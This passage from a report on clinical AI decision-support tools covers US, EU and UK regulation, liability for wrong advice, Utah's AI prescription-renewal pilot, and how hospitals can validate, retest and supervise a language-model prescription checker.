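A separate federal rule applies to electronic record systems, whether or not the tools inside them count as medical devices. The federal health-IT office certifies these systems, and US hospitals generally need a certified one to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. Since January 2025, certified systems have had to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool supplied by the system's vendor. These include the tool's purpose, the data used to build it, how well it performed, whether anyone tested it on outside data, and how often the vendor updates it. The rule's definition of a predictive tool is broad enough to include a language model that makes recommendations.

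The rule doesn't require a minimum level of accuracy. A vendor can comply by disclosing that a model performs badly or that nobody has validated it externally. The information is still useful to a hospital that knows what to look for. For example, a clear account of how Epic defined the onset of sepsis for its first sepsis model could have warned hospitals that the model might be learning from doctors' suspicions.

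In December 2025, the same office proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider plan to deregulate health IT. The comment period ended in February 2026. Vendors' duties stay the same unless the office adopts the proposal in a final rule. If it does, a one-year risk score could reach a hospital without FDA review, and the record vendor would have no federal duty to explain how it was built. Hospitals could still demand the information in their contracts, but small hospitals have less bargaining power than large systems.

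### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess any product in class IIa or above before it is sold.

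The AI Act builds on these classes. An AI system that is a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment, so most AI that advises on treatment will be high-risk. The maker must then manage risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical records and design the product for human oversight. The act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must, among other duties, assign trained staff to supervise the system.

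The EU has deferred these duties until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and until December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency triage of patients, so a triage tool may have to comply by the earlier date even though most decision support does not.

Device law may change before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revisions that would put some software in lower classes. They would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties don't apply directly, leaving the Commission to add requirements through device law. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the changes take effect. Supporters want to spare companies two overlapping sets of rules, but some protections would disappear if the Commission didn't recreate them.

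OpenEvidence cited the AI Act when it left the EU and the UK in 2026. The act's high-risk duties for medical devices had not yet begun to apply, although the Medical Device Regulation was already in application. The AI Act is also not law in the UK, so it can't fully explain why the company left the UK.

In Great Britain, the rules derive from older EU law and put more software in the lowest class than current EU law does. Makers can certify their own products in this class. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency plans to move some of this software into higher classes. England's health service also has mandatory safety standards for health software, which require both the supplier and the organisation using the software to keep a record of its hazards and appoint a clinician to oversee safety.

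### Who is liable when advice is wrong

A US malpractice case usually depends mainly on whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given. Suppose an AI tool recommends twice the normal dose of a drug, and the doctor prescribes it without checking. The recommendation is unlikely to excuse her if a competent doctor would have noticed the error. If she rejects the advice and gives the normal dose, she has a good defence even if the patient does badly.

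Rejecting correct advice is legally riskier when the advice matches normal practice. If a doctor overrides a tool's warning about a drug interaction without a good reason, the record of the override could become evidence against her. Doctors may respond by accepting more alerts than they should or by ordering extra tests to protect themselves.

In a 2021 experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how jurors might view a doctor's decision to accept or reject AI advice. The 2,000 US adults who took part each read about one such decision, after which the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care did not give doctors similar protection. Real juries hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and deliberate together, so their verdicts could differ.

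Groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is strongest for faults a doctor can't see, such as flawed training data, and weaker when the doctor ignores a clear warning from the tool. The duties the FDA imposes don't determine who compensates an injured patient, which is mainly a matter for state law and the courts.

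The exemption for decision support puts doctors in a harder legal position. It is based on the idea that the doctor reviews the advice and makes up her own mind, and a developer could use the same idea in court to argue that the decision was hers.

The EU has made it easier for injured patients to claim compensation from software developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients do not have to prove that the developer was negligent, but they generally still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm.

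### Prescription renewals without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state's AI office can temporarily relax state rules for companies that test new products under its supervision. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes controlled substances such as opioids.

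Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than choosing a treatment, because a clinician has already decided on the drug. But a renewal is a chance to notice that the patient has become pregnant, developed kidney disease or started another medicine. An AI system that doesn't check for these changes could continue a treatment that has become dangerous.

Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI acts alone. Even if they find no serious errors, the true serious error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The company reported that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Planning treatment is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and agreement with doctors doesn't show how patients fared.

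Utah can waive its own rules but not federal device law. Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations directly to patients doesn't qualify for the decision support exemption. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the August discussion paper treats prescribing as an example of a fully autonomous function. However, states license doctors and regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

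## How a hospital can validate and supervise a tool

Before a hospital relies on a decision support tool, it has to find out whether the tool works with its own patients, records and staff. Suppose the hospital is considering a language model that checks each new prescription against the patient's record and warns the doctor about a dangerous drug, dose or combination. It could introduce the tool in stages, specifying for each stage who makes the decision and what would be a reason to stop.

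### From first test to withdrawal

The limits in this table are examples, not published standards. A hospital should set its own limits before it sees any results, so that nobody can loosen them to fit the results.

| Stage | Main measure | Who decides | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the use | Written list of permitted and forbidden uses | Medication safety committee | Experts can't agree on what counts as dangerous |
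| Retrospective test | Share of known dangerous prescriptions caught | Chief pharmacist | The tool misses a whole type of potentially fatal error |
| Silent trial | Sensitivity and PPV on live patients | Medication safety committee | Sensitivity below 70%, or fewer than one alert in ten correct |
| Limited launch | Prescriptions changed for better and for worse | Committee and the heads of the wards involved | A serious injury linked to the tool, or too many harmful changes |
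| Wider use | The same measures on each new ward | Committee | Clearly worse results on a new ward |
| Monitoring | Alert rate, accuracy in samples, reports of harm | A named pharmacist | Any limit breached, which returns the tool to silent running |
| Withdrawal | Time taken to switch off, and errors afterwards | Duty pharmacist switches it off, committee decides on a restart | No restart until the cause is known and a retest passed |

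*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar path for models that choose heart-rhythm drugs, but adds a randomised trial before routine use. A single hospital could rarely run a trial large enough to measure effects on deaths or admissions.

A hospital might allow staff to use the model to check prescriptions for adults on general wards, but forbid uses such as checking children's doses, checking chemotherapy, and choosing a drug. Blocking the forbidden uses in the software is safer than relying on a policy document, because a doctor in a hurry may not remember the policy.

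For the retrospective test, the hospital needs each prescription as the doctor first wrote it. If a pharmacist corrected a dangerous dose an hour later, the final record shows only the safe one.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on 277 patients in north-west England, chosen to cover a wide range of complexity and risk. The model's failures came mainly from poor reasoning about context rather than gaps in its knowledge of drugs. For example, it applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient and made mistakes about how care works in practice. A pharmacology exam would have missed these faults. Including many high-risk patients in the sample helps find a tool's errors efficiently, but it makes the tool's positive predictive value look higher than it would be on an ordinary ward.

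### How many patients a silent trial needs

To estimate a sensitivity of p to within a margin of d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly this many dangerous prescriptions:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity near 80% with a margin of 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 246 dangerous prescriptions (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025). If 2% of patient encounters involve one, the hospital has to run the tool on about 12,300 encounters to find that many. A margin of 10 points reduces this to 62 dangerous prescriptions and 3,100 encounters.

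| Encounters per day | Time for a margin of 5 points | Time for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 days | 6 days |
| 100 | 4 months | 1 month |
| 10 | 3.4 years | 10 months |

*The silent trial*, which describes a silent trial of a kidney-scan model, lists sufficient patient volume among the conditions for success. A small hospital may take so long to see enough patients that the supplier replaces the model before the trial ends.

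Even large hospitals have trouble measuring a tool's sensitivity in subgroups of patients. If one patient in ten has severe kidney disease, a trial of 12,300 encounters would include only about 25 dangerous prescriptions for such patients, and the margin of error for that group would be 16 points. An overall sensitivity of 80% could then hide a much lower sensitivity for the patients most likely to be harmed by a wrong dose. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 123,000 encounters, or 41,000 if dangerous prescriptions were three times as common in this group.

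Someone also has to find the dangerous prescriptions that the tool missed. If a pharmacist spent five minutes on each of the 12,300 encounters, the review would take 1,025 hours. A faster but much less precise method is to review every encounter with an alert and a random sample of the rest. With a specificity of 90%, the tool would raise alerts in about 1,400 encounters, 197 of them correctly. Suppose pharmacists review those and 1,000 of the 10,900 without an alert, which takes 200 hours, about 80% less than a full review, and find five dangerous prescriptions that the tool missed. Scaled up to all 10,900, that implies about 54 missed prescriptions and a sensitivity of 78%. But the sample could easily have contained two or ten by chance, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%.

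### What happens to an alert nobody sees

If the hidden output flags a potentially fatal prescription, somebody should act on it. The hospital can have a pharmacist read the most severe alerts the same day and intervene when she agrees with them. The researchers should still count each case as it stood before her intervention.

A 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare and wide variation in how researchers report them (cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*). The approval process for these trials also varies. In the United States, a silent study usually qualifies for a faster ethics review, but the ethics board must also consider whether the tool is a medical device (*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*). In an English trial of software that reads chest X-rays, the hospital trust's governance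 teams could approve the silent stage as an evaluation of its own service. The trial team used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety file (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*).

A silent trial can't show what doctors will do with the alerts. It also can't directly establish whether a tool saves time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out. The limited launch is meant to answer these questions. The hospital might show the alerts on two wards for three months while pharmacists continue to check every prescription. For each alert, they would record the original prescription, the advice and the final prescription, so that the hospital can count harmful changes as well as helpful ones.

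DECIDE-AI, a reporting standard for this stage, covers early clinical evaluation, safety and human factors, according to *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*. McKinney and colleagues recommend TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for studies of language models, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Hospitals can use these lists to plan a study or to find gaps in a supplier's study. But the standards specify what to report without setting a minimum for the results, so a study of a dangerous tool can still satisfy every item.

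### Extra tests for language models

A language model can flag a prescription on one run and pass it on the next. A model that catches 80% of dangerous prescriptions might catch the same 80% every time, or it might have an 80% chance of catching each one. If it catches the same ones every time, a second check adds nothing. If each catch is a matter of chance, checking every prescription twice and alerting if either check flags it would raise sensitivity to 96%, although a false alarm rate of 10% could rise to 19%. The hospital has to run the same test cases several times to find out which is true. Five runs on 246 test cases are still not a substitute for 1,230 test cases, because repeated runs don't show how the model performs on other patients.

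McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a locked version of the model, keeping its settings fixed, and starting a new session for each case so that earlier cases can't influence the answer. The hospital should then use the same version and settings on its wards. If the supplier can't offer a locked version, the model may change after testing, and the test results may no longer apply.

Free-text advice also needs expert scoring. A warning to halve the dose may identify a real danger but suggest the wrong remedy, for instance if the patient should not have the drug at all. Two pharmacists can separately score whether the model found the danger and whether its suggested correction is safe, with a third to settle disagreements. A second language model can score more cases than people have time for. McKinney and colleagues advise choosing one from a different model family, because models can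 score answers from related models too highly, and having people check a sample of its scores.

### When to test again

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, issued joint guidance in September 2025. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to make sure they hear from suppliers about updates that might call for an unplanned performance check. It leaves open which updates those are. For the prescription checker, a reasonable list would be:

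| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| Supplier updates or replaces the model | Full set of test cases, then a short silent run |
| New prompt, settings or definition of a severe alert | Full set of test cases |
| New guideline or drug list | Cases it affects, plus a general sample |
| New laboratory units or record software | Check that data arrive correctly, then recent cases |
| New type of patient or ward | New silent trial |
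| Serious incident or unexplained change in alerts | Investigation, with the tool off if the cause is unclear |

The contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates and let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one. The hospital should not share its test cases with the supplier, which might otherwise tune the model to them.

A retest is much better at detecting a change in performance if the hospital runs the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose the old version caught 197 of 246 dangerous prescriptions. The new one catches five that the old one missed but misses 15 that the old one caught, so sensitivity falls from 80% to 76%. If the hospital had tested each version on a different group of 246 patients, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. On the same cases, the difference between 15 losses and five gains is statistically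 significant (p = 0.04 on McNemar's test, which compares paired results). Pharmacists can also read the 15 newly missed cases. If most of them involve blood thinners, the hospital should reject the update even if the average score is acceptable.

The number of alerts is the easiest thing to monitor between retests, but it is a poor guide to missed dangers. At a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the checker alerts in 11.4% of encounters. With 1,000 encounters a week, the weekly rate would vary between about 8% and 14% by chance alone. If sensitivity fell by half, the rate would drop only to 10.6%, which nobody would notice amid that variation. The hospital has to rerun its test cases regularly and have pharmacists review some encounters without an alert to detect such a failure.

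### When human review is a safeguard

In the Kenyan clinics that Sivanathan and colleagues describe, clinicians fully or partly adopted most of the harmful advice they received. Suppliers and hospitals often answer safety concerns by pointing out that a clinician makes the final decision, but this human review is more likely to work if five conditions hold.

The reviewer needs enough time and expertise to judge the advice. The checker would raise about 114 alerts per 1,000 encounters, which would take nearly four hours to review at two minutes each. If the hospital doesn't provide those hours, doctors will dismiss the alerts without reading them properly. A junior doctor may be able to confirm an allergy but not a dose for a patient on dialysis, so some alerts should go to a pharmacist.

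A clinician needs to see the facts behind a tool's advice. An alert about kidney function should show the test result, its date and the guideline passage that supports the alert. If she sees only the model's summary, she may approve advice without noticing that it is based on a result from last year.

The fourth condition is that doctors have the authority to reject an alert without a supervisor's permission. Managers shouldn't rank doctors by how many alerts they accept, because that would push doctors to follow bad advice as well as good.

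The hospital has to audit the advice doctors accept as well as the advice they reject. If it questions them only about alerts they override, doctors will learn that accepting is safer for them, and the wrong advice they accept will go unexamined. A small audit can miss harmful advice. If reviewers check 60 accepted alerts and find none harmful, the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as 5%.

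### Advising first or checking afterwards

The prescription checker comments on a decision the doctor has already made, so a dangerous prescription gets through only if she writes it and the tool then misses it or she dismisses the warning. A tool that recommends the drug first may save her more time, but it can introduce an error she would never have made, and her review may be the only thing that stops it.

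A checker can still do harm if doctors come to depend on it. Suppose a doctor working alone would write a dangerous prescription in 2% of encounters. The checker flags 80% of these and she acts on half of the correct warnings, so dangerous prescriptions remain in 1.2% of encounters. If she becomes less careful because she expects the tool to catch her mistakes, the benefit shrinks. It disappears once she writes dangerous prescriptions in 3.3% of encounters, because 60% of those would remain, which brings the rate back to 2%. She could also change a good prescription because of a false warning.

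A tool that advises doctors before they decide could do better than one that checks their decisions afterwards, if its recommendations were accurate enough. Experiments haven't settled which order is safer when the advice is wrong. But hospitals have a practical reason to start with a checker, since doctors will still be making the decisions themselves if it fails or the hospital switches it off.

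### Guidance for hospitals

The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias and training. It recommends that hospitals put people with suitable technical expertise in charge and keep their boards informed. Hospitals should base how closely they monitor a tool on how near it is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong, so a prescription checker needs more frequent monitoring than scheduling software. They should treat unsafe recommendations as patient safety events, even when nobody was hurt, and share anonymised details with an independent body.

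The guidance is deliberately high-level and doesn't specify a minimum sensitivity or sample size, so a hospital could claim to follow it after a very weak test. In 2026, CHAI added more detailed playbooks on subjects such as risk assessment and managing suppliers. In the same month, the Joint Commission launched a certification programme that examines a hospital's governance and monitoring but does not certify individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Certification is therefore evidence that a hospital has a process for catching bad tools, but it doesn't show that every tool the hospital uses is good. The programme is voluntary, and Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* adds that organisations can apply without being accredited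 by the Joint Commission. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate.

### How many hospitals test their models

Among US hospitals that used predictive models, 61% tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive's report on a study by Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, January 2025).

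Chang and colleagues have since published figures for 2024. They found that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Those totals include hospitals that tested only a few of their models, so comparing them with the earlier figures may overstate progress. The share of hospitals that tested most or all of their models is a fairer comparison, because the earlier figures are close to Chang and colleagues' 2023 results on that measure.

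| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least some models after launch | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored most or all models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

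Nearly all the improvement came from hospitals that extended testing to more of their models, while the share that did any testing hardly changed. The survey didn't measure the quality of the tests, so a check on 50 patients counts the same as one on 50,000. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had tested for bias.

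*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that, of 1,752 hospitals that used predictive models, 46.7% tested most or all of them for accuracy and bias and also monitored them after launch. Another 32.6% did none of these three checks for most of their models, yet 28.2% of this group already had generative AI in their electronic records. These hospitals may have tested their generative AI more carefully than their predictive models, but the survey provides no evidence of this.

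Local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger system. Nong and colleagues suggest that other hospitals may skip it because of cost, a lack of technical staff or financial incentive, or a belief that it isn't required (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

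In 2024, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four groups. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but each may assume that another is watching, so one named person should have the power to switch a tool off.

### Who should do the testing

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that hospitals should evaluate AI in the setting where they will use it, because differences between patient populations cause most prediction failures. The errors Normand and colleagues found support this view, since a model that is wrong about how care works in practice may fail at one hospital but not another.

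One argument against leaving validation to each hospital is the expense. At an assumed $80 an hour for a pharmacist, the full review of 12,300 encounters would cost about $82,000, excluding statisticians and software. If 100 hospitals each did the same for one tool, they would spend $8.2 million, and the smallest would still wait years for an answer. A central assurance laboratory could test the tool once on records from many hospitals, with enough patients to examine subgroups. However, its result would apply only to the version it tested, and a laboratory that depends on suppliers' fees would have a reason to please them. The laboratory also couldn't check whether a particular hospital's software sends the model the right data.

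Evidence from the supplier is the cheapest for a hospital to obtain, but there may be little of it. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 approved products that analyse eye images and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 19% of them. Only 38% of the published studies were independent of the manufacturer, and only 27% reported which version of the software they had tested. Evidence for prescribing tools may be better or worse, but a hospital can still ask suppliers whether peer-reviewed studies exist, whether they were independent and which software version they tested.

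Hospitals can combine the three approaches. A laboratory or a group of hospitals can measure sensitivity, which requires thousands of patients, while each hospital checks its own installation for faults, which requires far fewer. If a faulty connection drops the kidney results from 5% of records, a pharmacist who compares 60 random records with what the model received has a 95% chance of finding the fault. The check takes five hours at five minutes a record, so even a hospital with ten encounters a day can repeat it after every update.
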